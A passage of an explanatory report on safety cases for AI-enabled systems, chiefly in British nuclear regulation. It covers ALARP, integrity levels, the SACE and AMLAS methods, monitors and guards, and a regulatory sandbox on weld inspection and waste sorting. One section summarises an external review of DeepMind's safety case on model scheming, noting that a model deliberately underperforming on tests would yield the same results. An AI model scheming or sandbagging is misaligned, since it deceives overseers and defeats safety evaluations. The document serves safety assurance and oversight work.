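# Safety cases for AI-enabled systems and the roadmap of criteria for accepting higher integrity and autonomy

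## What is a safety case, and why is AI hard to fit into one?

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain a company needs one before it can run a nuclear reactor or an offshore oil platform, and railways, military aircraft and chemical plants have similar documents. The method was developed for equipment that engineers specify in advance and can analyse part by part, such as valves, relays and conventional software. Nuclear companies now also want to use artificial intelligence, for example to inspect welds or sort radioactive waste. They have to work out what the safety case should contain for an AI-enabled system, which is the whole arrangement of people, procedures and conventional equipment in which at least one component is AI. They also have to decide what they would need to show before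 giving the AI a more critical job, or the same job with less supervision.

### Origins

The safety case originated in nuclear licensing. Britain's nuclear inspectorate began work in 1960, and the duty to have a safety case still rests on the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and the conditions attached to each site licence. The offshore oil industry adopted the idea after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for every installation, and regulations made this law in 1992.

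The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, defines a safety case in its Safety Assessment Principles, the criteria its inspectors apply. According to the 2014 edition, as quoted in ONR's workshop presentation *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a safety case describes a facility's hazards, the faults and accidents that could happen there, and the reasonably practicable measures against them. It also sets out "the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence".

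A case can follow this form and still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 servicemen. Fuel pipes ran close to hot ducting, a hazard created by the original design and two later modifications, and the aircraft's safety case had missed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, listed the habits that make such documents useless, including excessive length, obscure language, a focus on compliance alone, and reasoning that assumes its own conclusion. Length is still a concern. In June 2026 ONR replaced two of its guides for inspectors with a single guide. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) lists as one aim returning safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents.

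### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is the statement to be shown, evidence is the set of facts that bear on it, and the argument is the reasoning that gets from one to the other. ONR illustrated the three with a simplified, hypothetical crane that lifts radioactive waste out of an old silo. Hydrogen can build up in the waste. A sudden release could ignite and breach the silo, so the operator has passive ventilation, a supply of argon to keep the atmosphere inert, and a programmable device that stops the crane's grab from digging too deep. For the depth limiter, the trail runs roughly as follows:

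- Claim: when the crane needs the depth limiter, it fails less than one time in ten.
- Argument: its makers followed an accepted standard from specification to final test, and independent engineers then checked the product, so a dangerous fault is unlikely to remain.
- Evidence: test records that trace back to the specification, an analysis of the source code, independent tests without a dangerous failure, and an analysis of how the hardware can fail.

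Where safety depends heavily on software, ONR expects the argument to include both "production excellence", which is good practice throughout development, and "independent confidence building", which is an outside check. A real safety case uses many such arguments to support one top claim. For the silo, that claim is that the operator has reduced the hydrogen risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

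### Goal-setting law and ALARP

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is the British legal test for whether a dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the safety of an installation or activity, has reduced risk enough. The test is part of goal-setting law, which states what a company has to achieve but, unlike prescriptive law, doesn't specify the steps. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on a project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of AI, presents this flexibility as an advantage for new technology, since rules-based regimes often have to wait for legislation and standards to mature.

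ALARP deliberately favours safety over cost. A dutyholder may reject a further safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Some risks are intolerable, while others are small enough to count as broadly acceptable, though the duty to consider reasonable improvements still applies to them. In practice, dutyholders usually show that they have followed relevant good practice, meaning the standards and methods regulators already recognise, rather than setting out costs and benefits side by side.

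That habit is a problem for AI. No rule forbids a neural network in a nuclear plant, but ONR describes good practice for AI in the sector as still emerging and lacking the extensive use or regulatory scrutiny that would validate it. A dutyholder who proposes AI therefore has to build much more of the argument from scratch than one who proposes a conventional pump and can cite decades of agreed standards.

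### Integrity levels

Engineers give each safety function an integrity level, a grade for how dependable it must be, with stricter requirements at higher levels. The most widely used scheme is the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, each SIL corresponds to a band for the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not work when needed. British nuclear practice uses three classes instead, and the bands that ONR gives for them correspond numerically to those of the SILs.

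| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | British nuclear class with the same band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | below 0.1, down to 0.01 | Class 3 |
| SIL 2 | below 0.01, down to 0.001 | Class 2 |
| SIL 3 | below 0.001, down to 0.0001 | Class 1 |
| SIL 4 | below 0.0001, down to 0.00001 | Class 1 |

Functions that work continuously have limits on how often they may fail in a given period. Aviation has development assurance levels, from E up to A, and the car industry has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A up to D. Neither scale converts neatly into safety integrity levels (SILs), because each industry grades hazards differently.

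In the crane example, ventilation is Class 1, argon is Class 2 and the depth limiter is only Class 3. The limiter is the most complex of the three, and ONR's example relies on it least. Designers who want to use AI often arrive at a similar arrangement.

Under the standards described in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), engineers rate the risk of a malfunction, use that rating to determine the safety integrity level (SIL), and then choose from tables of engineering measures for that SIL. The SIL sets both a probability target and a set of measures for hardware, but only the measures for software.

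### Autonomy levels

An autonomy level grades how far the AI decides and acts without a person's approval. The British safety consultancy Adelard proposed four levels in a study for ONR, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). (Adelard writes "AI-modulated" where others write "AI-enabled", on the ground that "enabled" presupposes a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.)

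| Level | What the AI does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Supplies information and leaves its interpretation to the operator | A language model that finds plant documents |
| Advice | Suggests a conclusion or an action, which a person has to accept before anything happens | A camera system that flags a person in the picture |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within fixed limits, while an operator can step in | Control of the flow through one pipe |
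| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several connected systems, with little oversight | A vehicle that plans its own route |

The important boundary is between advice and limited control, because above it the AI can act before anyone has agreed. The levels below it depend on the operator's judgement, which is not always a strong safeguard. An operator can check a wrong figure against another instrument, but may never notice that a summary left something out. When the AI gives advice, operators may trust it on hard cases because it did well on easy ones, or ignore a true alarm after too many false ones.

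Autonomy and integrity are separate scales. An AI tool that helps engineers design or maintain a reactor's protection system takes no action itself, but an undetected error could remain in that system until the reactor needs it. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, places such tools among the uses whose failure could significantly affect safety. By contrast, a robot that plans all its own movements inside a closed area where it cannot hurt anyone or damage anything important is fully autonomous, but its integrity level can be low or nil.

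Grading by consequence requires care because an AI system may cause harm indirectly. The three regulators give the example of a system that uses maintenance data from a nuclear power station's turbines to recommend less maintenance. Although turbines are not reactor safety equipment, a turbine that is maintained less may trip more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, and each shutdown places another demand on the reactor's protection system.

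### What changes when a component learns from data

Suppose the silo's operator replaced the depth limiter with a neural network that estimates from camera images how deep the grab has gone. Developers collect images labelled with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels well enough, so nobody writes rules for the network. The hazard and the claim would be the same as before, but most of the evidence would be different.

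With conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement in the specification through the design to particular lines of code and the test that checks them. A neural network starts from a much looser requirement, such as "recognise when the grab is too deep", and the training images determine the rest. Adelard concludes that the training data are, in effect, the specification. If few images show dust or poor light, the specification has a gap that nobody intended and that no reviewer can find by reading it.

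More careful development would help only so far. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could usually write ordinary software to produce it, so AI tends to come in exactly where a complete specification is out of reach. (By that reasoning the depth limiter should stay as it is. A depth limit is easy to specify. Recognising a damaged waste drum is not.)

Of the other evidence, the hardware analysis still applies. Source code analysis can still show that the program running the network will not crash, but it reveals almost nothing about the weights, which determine the network's behaviour. Production excellence is also much weaker evidence for a trained network. In conventional development, each stage finds and removes faults left by the stage before. To correct an error in a trained network, developers change the data or the training rather than a faulty line of code.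 This may also change the network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the error, so every update creates a new problem for the safety case.

#### What counts as a failure

Hazard analysis normally begins with a list of the ways each component can fail. Engineers can still write this list for an AI component with a narrow output. For example, a network can overestimate or underestimate depth, and a detector can miss an object or report one that is not there. But engineers cannot say which inputs will cause these failures.

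For broader tasks, it is hard even to list what counts as a failure. A language model that summarises plant data may leave out a reading, and whether that is a failure depends on what the operator needed to know. A planning system may begin a good plan with a move so unusual that it looks like a malfunction, and an operator or automatic monitor might then interrupt correct behaviour. A system can also meet its written requirements and still do something nobody wanted. Adelard concludes that a safety case's claim to detect and mitigate failures is hard to support without a clear definition of failure.

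Safety standards add a complication because they treat hardware and software differently. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can give it a failure rate. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure each time, and the standards address them with development measures instead of probabilities. Adler and Klaes argue that a new table of measures for AI could not be matched to the effectiveness of the existing measures at each SIL, because the standards never state how effective those measures are for ordinary code.

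In principle, the failures of a trained network are systematic too. But nobody can describe in advance the inputs that cause them, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random. Engineers then have to reason about the network's failures as they would about a relay's, but without the failure statistics they have for relays.

#### How far testing can go

Testing could in theory supply those statistics, but no one can test every possible input. With a conventional device, engineers can usually infer how it will behave between the inputs they tested. If a limiter works at five metres and at ten, they have good reason to expect it to work at seven. A neural network's output, however, can change abruptly between two inputs that look almost alike, so good results on a set of images give weak assurance about the images in between, and the number of possible images is enormous.

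Test results also depend on the mix of inputs. A network tends to do best on inputs that were common in its training data, and an average score doesn't show how it performs on rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If the lighting in the silo changes or the camera ages, the old score may no longer apply. Many networks report a confidence value with each answer, but Adelard warns against reading it as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation.

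According to Adler and Klaes, learned models usually misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs on common tasks, even after developers have applied many of the established measures. SIL 4 allows at most one failure in ten thousand demands. The misclassification range would correspond to SIL 1 and SIL 2, but the comparison is rough because some misclassifications do no harm, a system may observe the same object several times, and the figures date from 2022. A better model would have a lower error rate, but a rate measured on test data might still not hold in the plant.

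#### The regulators' statement of 2024

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability" of any AI component. They added that this makes it difficult to trust such a component to perform a function with any level of integrity. Anyone can measure how often a model errs on a test set, so the regulators must mean that no method exists to turn that measurement into a failure probability that a safety case could use. Without that probability, a dutyholder cannot place the component in any SIL band. The regulators' paper sets out principles, not requirements or guidance.

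None of the three appears to have withdrawn or revised the statement. The American regulator, the NRC, last updated its page on outside AI work on 5 November 2026, and the page still presents the 2024 paper and mentions no successor. Adelard's March 2026 study reached much the same view, that with current technology an AI component cannot achieve the reliability of conventional software.

ONR has become somewhat more hopeful about whole systems. In April 2026 it reported that research had still found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but it saw indications that suitable safety and architectural design may allow an adequate demonstration of safety in some applications. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position, and both of the report's trial uses involved narrow models that learn one task from labelled examples and then stay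 fixed. Such models are far easier to check than a general-purpose generative model used across many tasks. A radiographer, for example, can look at a weld and judge whether the AI was right about a defect.

It may be possible to fit AI into a safety case by showing that the whole system is safe, rather than the AI component by itself. ALARP allows this because it applies to the risk of the whole activity, not the quality of each part. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The AI system might damage the containment, but if that risk is negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers no longer receive, the dutyholder has a case for using it, even though nobody can quantify how often it will fail.

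## What does a safety case for an AI-enabled system contain?

A safety case for an AI-enabled system contains an argument about the whole system, which includes a more detailed argument about the AI component. The table lists the usual parts, roughly in the order engineers work on them.

| Part | Question | Usual evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System boundary and the AI's role | What belongs to the system, and what does the AI decide or do? | Description of the architecture; division of duties between people and AI |
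| Operating domain | In what conditions may the system work? | Description of the domain; scenarios checked against field data |
| Hazard analysis | How could the system cause harm? | Analysis of decisions and failures; independent review |
| Safety requirements for the AI | What must the AI component achieve? | Measurable targets, each traced back to a hazard |
| Data | Do the data represent the conditions of use? | Data specification; checks on labels and coverage |
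| Training | Why this model, trained in this way? | Development log; comparison of candidate models |
| Test evidence | Does the model meet its targets on new inputs? | Independent tests, simulation, mathematical proofs, trials |
| Architecture | What prevents harm when the AI is wrong? | Tests of monitors and guards; analysis of shared failures |
| Human supervision | Can a person notice a problem and act in time? | Timed trials with operators; training records |
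| Security | Could an attacker defeat the other measures? | Threat analysis; control of access to data and models |
| Limits of use | What happens at the edge of the operating domain? | Tests of boundary detection and of the fallback |
| Residual risk | What risk remains, and who accepts it? | Risk estimate compared with the acceptance criteria |
| Arrangements for change | Which changes require new evidence? | Change procedure; version records; plan for revalidation |

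Most of these parts also appear in the safety case for a conventional machine. The parts on data and training are new, and AI makes several of the others harder.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York has published a method for each of the two arguments. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system. Its companion, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers a single component that learns from data. Both include argument patterns, which are outline arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system.

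### SACE: the whole system

SACE has eight stages. Engineers work through them alongside their ordinary safety engineering and go back whenever a later stage turns up something new. One of the guide's recurring examples is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. For such a robot, the stages run roughly as follows:

1. Operating context. Engineers write down what the robot does by itself (it drives, but a person loads it), where it will work and which situations it will meet there. A description that lists "walls" without their material would miss glass, which some laser sensors cannot detect.
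2. Hazardous scenarios. They go through the robot's decisions and work out which choices could hurt someone.
3. Safe operating concept. They set requirements for the behaviour of the whole robot, such as sounding a warning when it moves near a person. They may also define a reduced operating domain for use after a fault, for example a lower top speed once a long-range sensor has failed.
4. Safety requirements. They divide these requirements among subsystems and then components, and check at each level that the original purpose has survived.
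5. Design. They justify the architecture, including any backup components and monitors.
6. Hazardous failures. They look for hazards that the chosen design has introduced. If the object detector turns out to miss glass walls, they might add a sensor of a different type.
7. Operation outside the domain. They show that the robot can tell when it is leaving its operating domain and that it stays safe if it does.
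8. Verification. They show by testing, simulation or mathematical proof that the robot meets its requirements.

The hazard analysis in the second stage is probably the biggest change from conventional practice. For each decision, engineers list the true state of the world, the robot's estimate of that state, and the actions the robot could take. A robot that fails to detect an object in its path and carries straight on will hit it. Stopping for an object it has detected may also be a hazard, because a stationary robot can block a corridor. The method also catches errors unrelated to perception, such as when an automatic insulin pump correctly detects a rise in a patient's blood sugar but leaves the dose unchanged.

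The seventh stage can be difficult because many boundaries are hard to measure. For example, a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow still has to respond to sleet. Engineers often give the machine a simpler and stricter limit than the real one. A drone that is allowed to fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might treat 12 km/h as its limit, which leaves a margin for slow or inaccurate sensors.

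SACE covers only work done before a system enters service. Hawkins and colleagues assume that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, so the dutyholder has to supply its own acceptance criteria.

### AMLAS: the machine-learning component

AMLAS begins once engineers have assigned a safety requirement to a component that learns from data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using the example of a camera-based detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

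In the first stage, scoping, engineers establish what the car needs from the detector. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then estimate how many signs the car will pass and how many camera frames will show each one, and derive a requirement for a single frame. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

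These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the detector relies on the rest of the car. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, a detector could meet the 1% limit and still report a phantom sign every three or four seconds. The software that applies the brakes therefore has to wait until the detector has reported a sign in several frames. A branch or a patch of fog that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so extra frames help less with missed signs than they would if each miss were independent. In that case, the chance of missing a sign three times in a row would be 1 in 8,000.

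In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into targets that suit machine learning. For the stop signs, they use mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The detector must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Because a combined score can hide poor performance on one of its components, engineers must also show that a model scoring 0.90 would meet the three original requirements.

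The third stage deals with data, which should have four properties:

- Relevance: the data resemble what the system will meet in use. Images from Germany, for example, may contain road signs that do not exist in Britain.
- Accuracy: the labels are correct, including the outline drawn around each sign.
- Balance: there are enough examples of each kind of object.
- Completeness: the data cover the full range of conditions.

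Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The stop-sign example has six conditions, each with three or four grades, which makes 1,728 combinations, not counting different types of sign, though some combinations cannot occur. If developers have too few images of heavy rain, they can create synthetic ones, but they need a reason to believe these resemble real rain. They also divide the data into three sets: one for development, one for their own tests, and one for verification, which they do not use while building the model.

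The fourth stage is training. Developers log their choices and the reasons for them, then compare candidate models. If several candidates meet every requirement, the choice depends on whether a missed sign or a false alarm would do more harm.

Hazard analysis can also change how a system is trained. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. The original system recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers altered the system's inputs and included a penalty for large dose changes in its training objective, and the figure fell to 8%. A safety case would still have to justify a rate more than twice the clinicians'.

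In the fifth stage, verification, testers independent of the developers test the model on deliberately difficult images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. In some cases they can prove mathematically that a given amount of fog will not change the model's answer for any image in the test set. Paterson and colleagues note that such methods could not yet handle the larger networks common in industry, and a proof about the test images doesn't extend to other images.

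The sixth stage is deployment. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the model, which stores its weights less precisely and may perform worse, so engineers repeat the tests on the real hardware. They also record their assumptions about the camera and the expected inputs so that someone can later check whether they still hold.

An independent team has applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, and Hawkins, one of its creators, has applied it with colleagues to a satellite that detects wildfires. AMLAS works best for models trained on labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to set precise safety metrics and justify the data requirements. AMLAS gives a dutyholder a good way to organise the evidence, but it does not determine how much is enough.

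### Joining the arguments together

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument connects the York methods in one structure. An ethical argument at the top addresses who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The system argument, based on SACE, sits below it, followed by arguments about the AI models. A model with one purpose gets an AMLAS argument, while a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, gets a different kind. The links are meant to let a reader trace a harm at the top down to a particular requirement, dataset or test.

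The safety argument for general-purpose models is the least developed. Their makers do not know every setting in which people will use them, so they usually argue that a model lacks some dangerous capability, or that safeguards control that capability. Habli and colleagues accept that such claims are useful, but not that they are enough to establish safety, because safety depends on the setting. A hospital that used a language model to summarise patients' notes would still need an argument about its own notes and doctors, and about the consequences of leaving something out of a summary.

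Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, take a different approach. York prescribes an order of work, whereas Lee and colleagues classify the pieces from which people build a case, and offer templates for combining them. They distinguish three types of claim:

- Assertion-based: the system is safe, or at least as safe as some alternative.
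- Constrained: the system is safe within stated limits, for example when authorised staff use it on internal documents.
- Capability-limited: the system is safe because it cannot do certain things.

Their classification divides the last type in two. A system may stay off the internet because it has no connection or because the model has learned to refuse to go online. An engineer can check that there is no connection, but a learned refusal might fail under an unusual prompt.

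Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies and found three common weaknesses. Many claims that a system was "no worse than" an existing one did not establish how safe the existing one was. Authors often gave no standard for the quality of their evidence, such as how recent or independent it had to be. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring the system in service. The York methods address the quality of evidence fairly well, but both focus on the period before a system enters use.

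### When the AI cannot be shown to be dependable

Even with these methods, nobody can turn an AI component's test results into a failure probability, a difficulty that the three nuclear regulators described in 2024. A dutyholder can partly avoid this problem by having the AI do the difficult work while safety depends mainly on simpler equipment that stops the AI's mistakes from causing harm. Engineers can analyse that equipment with conventional methods.

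A monitor checks the AI for signs of trouble, and a guard limits what its outputs can do, for instance by blocking any command above a fixed value. Independent protection, such as an emergency shutdown system, measures the state of the plant and acts regardless of the AI. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone stabilised by an AI component, where a monitor can block unexpectedly large changes of direction before they reach the propellers. In another arrangement from aviation, a monitor hands control to a conventional, perhaps less capable, program when the AI's performance drops below a threshold.

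Suppose that an AI system drove the crane in the waste silo, and that the conventional depth limiter stayed in place. The argument might look like this:

- Claim: the grab very rarely digs too deep.
- Argument: when the AI sends a dangerous command, the limiter stops the grab, and the two have no sensor, software or power supply in common.
- Evidence: conventional analysis and tests of the limiter, a cautious estimate of how often the AI will send such commands, and a search for anything that could disable both.

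To estimate the risk, engineers multiply the frequency of dangerous commands by the chance that the limiter fails to stop one. If the AI sent one dangerous command a year, a limiter that failed one time in ten would let the grab dig too deep about once a decade. A limiter that failed one time in a thousand would do so about once in a thousand years. The dutyholder still has to put some upper bound on the AI's errors, but the bound can be pessimistic. (If dangerous commands came much more often than once a year, IEC 61508 would set a limit on the limiter's failures per hour instead.)

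This argument depends on being able to detect the failure, which is easiest where harm follows from a physical quantity with a known limit, such as depth, speed or temperature. Even then, engineers have to set a limit tight enough to prevent harm but loose enough that the guard doesn't keep interrupting normal work. Hawkins and colleagues call this one of the biggest challenges in using monitors.

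The protection must also be independent of the AI. The relevant probability is that the limiter fails when the AI has already failed. If both relied on one camera and dust covered the lens, that probability could be close to one, even if the limiter rarely failed overall. A second copy of the same neural network adds very little, because it will make the same mistakes. Different networks may also share mistakes if their developers used the same images. SACE permits a monitor to take the same inputs as the component it checks, which is reasonable when the fault lies in the component but not when the input is misleading.

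Finally, the system needs a safe state and enough time to reach it. A crane can usually reach one by stopping, but a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard, and so does an insulin pump that stops delivering insulin. For systems like these, the fallback has to keep part of the service going, and it needs its own safety argument.

The approach fails when the AI's output is wrong but plausible. SACE adds "erroneous but credible" to the prompts that engineers use to look for possible failures. If an AI system reports that a cracked waste drum is sound, no fixed limit will catch the error, because "sound" is a normal output. A monitor could only catch it by recognising the crack, which is the task that required AI. Habli and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, whose performance is hard to judge during use because no correct answer is available for comparison.

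Another type of measurement, such as a leak test, might then reveal the damage, or a person could inspect the drum. The dutyholder could instead restrict the AI to decisions where a wrong answer does little harm. So monitors and guards can support a strong claim about an AI system that moves a crane, but usually a much weaker one about an AI system that makes judgements.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates at Adelard for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates use separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and include a claim that the guards are adequate in combination. Without that claim, a case could show that each guard works and still leave a hazard that none of them covers.

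### Supervision, security and remaining risk

Designers often add a human supervisor as the final safeguard, but people are not very good at supervising. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 70 miles per hour, the car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. Supervisors also lose concentration, and they lose skill because they rarely take control. When they have to step in, the situation is usually difficult. A safety case that relies on a supervisor therefore needs trials in which supervisors have been idle for a realistic period before the fault appears.

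Neither SACE nor AMLAS has a stage for security. This is a serious gap, because an attacker who altered the training data, the model or the camera feed could invalidate much of the other evidence. Habli and colleagues call for integrating safety and security assurance more closely. At a minimum, a dutyholder would need to show who can change each of these, how it would detect tampering, and whether the same attack could disable both the AI and its guard.

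Some risk will remain, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. The Law Commission asked the British public whether self-driving cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, or the average driver. No option won a majority. Nuclear dutyholders have a legal test, ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), but it still depends on an honest estimate of the risk. Hawkins and colleagues add that the people who accept a risk are often not the people exposed to it, so the case should record the basis for the decision and explain it to those affected.

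The arrangements for change set out when the dutyholder must repeat this work. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument for a change into two claims, that it is the right change and that engineers have made it correctly. Retraining makes both claims harder to support because it has side effects.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

A team can complete every part of a safety case and still reach the wrong conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for reasons why it is, so Leveson would have them try to show that it is unsafe.

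The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod aircraft. In his 2009 review, Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the case largely as documentation, and so missed the fire hazard. Teams working on AI systems could easily make the same mistake, since a high test score reassures people much as a long service record does. Argument patterns may add to the danger, because a team can fill in every blank without thinking hard about any of them. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their own templates as scaffolding to help users develop their understanding.

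Supporters of safety cases lack strong evidence to answer Leveson. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt the method because it looks sensible, not because studies have proved that it works. Supporters do have practices that should make bias less likely.

The team can record objections inside the safety case. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Suppose the claim is that a detector finds 95% of stop signs in fog. A test in which it found only 80% would be a rebutting defeater, because it suggests that the claim is false. The discovery that all the foggy test images were synthetic would be an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the evidence for the claim, though the claim might still be true. The team has to answer each defeater or list it as a remaining doubt. It can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not safe.

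A biased team may write down only the objections it can answer, so independent review matters more. SACE ties the reviewers' independence to the system's risk. Design reviewers may need to come from another organisation if the risk is high, but can be colleagues who did not work on the design if it is low.

The other practice is to make confidence explicit. SACE requires engineers to explain separately why certain points in the argument should be believed. For example, they must show that they have dealt with every hazard on their list and also explain why they think the list is complete. Attempts to express confidence as a number are less convincing. Bloomfield and colleagues call the necessary calculation "very much a research topic" and expect that in many cases engineers will simply judge the confidence adequate.

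### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Independent reviewers recently examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most capable humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

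Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, assessed this argument by the standards of safety engineering. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for its clear structure, but found that several basic parts were missing or vague:

- Purpose: they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had written it as research.
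- System boundary: DeepMind did not specify whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- Operating domain: the case applied to "internal deployment", but did not identify the teams, the tasks or the oversight. It might have meant a few researchers or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- Acceptance criterion: there was no definition of severe harm. The reviewers had to supply one, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident.
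- Hazard analysis: DeepMind had published no full risk assessment, no safety requirements based on one, and no analysis of how rigorous the case needed to be.
- Duration: there was no account of what would make the case invalid, even though developers want models to improve at some of the abilities whose absence it relied on.

The reviewers also challenged a central premise, that people working under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, and a saboteur might find it harder to get a harmful change approved.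 Still, they show that a single change that passes ordinary checks can do enormous damage, and DeepMind had offered little evidence to the contrary.

The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the more important claim that it would lack them in actual use. The tasks covered a limited range. DeepMind also had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and a model that deliberately underperformed would produce the same results.

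The review has limits too. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, had helped devise the method the review used. If DeepMind meant the case only as research, some of the criticisms are less serious.

Even so, a safety engineer would normally settle most of the missing parts before testing began, and better tests of the model would not have supplied them. The reviewers argued that when the possible harm is severe, tests of a model whose inner workings nobody understands are not enough to justify a decision. Like aviation and nuclear regulators, they would also expect evidence about how the developer builds its models and manages safety.

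## What does such a case look like for a real system?

Between September 2025 and March 2026, British regulators and four nuclear companies drafted parts of safety cases for AI systems that the companies hope to use. They worked in a regulatory sandbox, a series of workshops in which companies can try out an argument before they have to submit a real one. The proposals fell into two use cases:

- Weld inspection, proposed by Rolls-Royce Submarines and by NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station. AI examines radiographs (images made by passing radiation through the metal) and looks for defects.
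- Waste characterisation, proposed by Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services. AI picks out items of radioactive waste for sorting, or estimates how runny a sludge is.

All the models stay fixed after training. ONR chose image analysis because the technology seemed close to ready and because AI is good at recognising patterns. More than 20 people from ten organisations took part, according to ONR. They first settled what each system was for in short online sessions, then held day-long meetings in person to work on the hardest parts of each argument.

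ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it said the outcome would depend on the detailed design. The companies had little time to comment on the report. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team of regulators would assess any real application, so the mock cases are useful as worked examples but a dutyholder could not cite them as precedents.

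### The three main claims

Each mock case had the same three main claims: the requirements for the system are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and the system meets them in the future. These claims come from a structure that Adelard drew up for an earlier trial of the sandbox, which ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes. Adelard's version also included a linking claim that a system which meets its requirements is acceptably safe. Without that claim, the case could hold for a weld inspection system that meets its target but still lets too many defects through.

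A claim tree for the weld proposal might look like this. The three numbered claims and the linking claim follow the sandboxes, and the rest is illustrative.

- Top claim: with AI inspecting the welds, the risk of a radioactive leak is as low as reasonably practicable.
  - Linking claim: an inspection system that meets its requirements achieves this.
    - Evidence: an analysis of what happens if a defective weld enters service, and of the other measures that would prevent or reveal a leak.
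  - Claim 1: the requirements are sufficiently defined.
    - "Actionable defect" has a definition by type, size and position. Evidence: structural analysis of the welds.
    - The detection target and the limit on false alarms suit the consequences of each error. Evidence: hazard analysis; comparison with inspection by people.
    - The operating domain covers the metals, weld shapes and imaging equipment in use. Evidence: a survey of real films.
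  - Claim 2: the system meets the requirements initially.
    - The training films represent the operating domain. Evidence: data records; checks on the labels.
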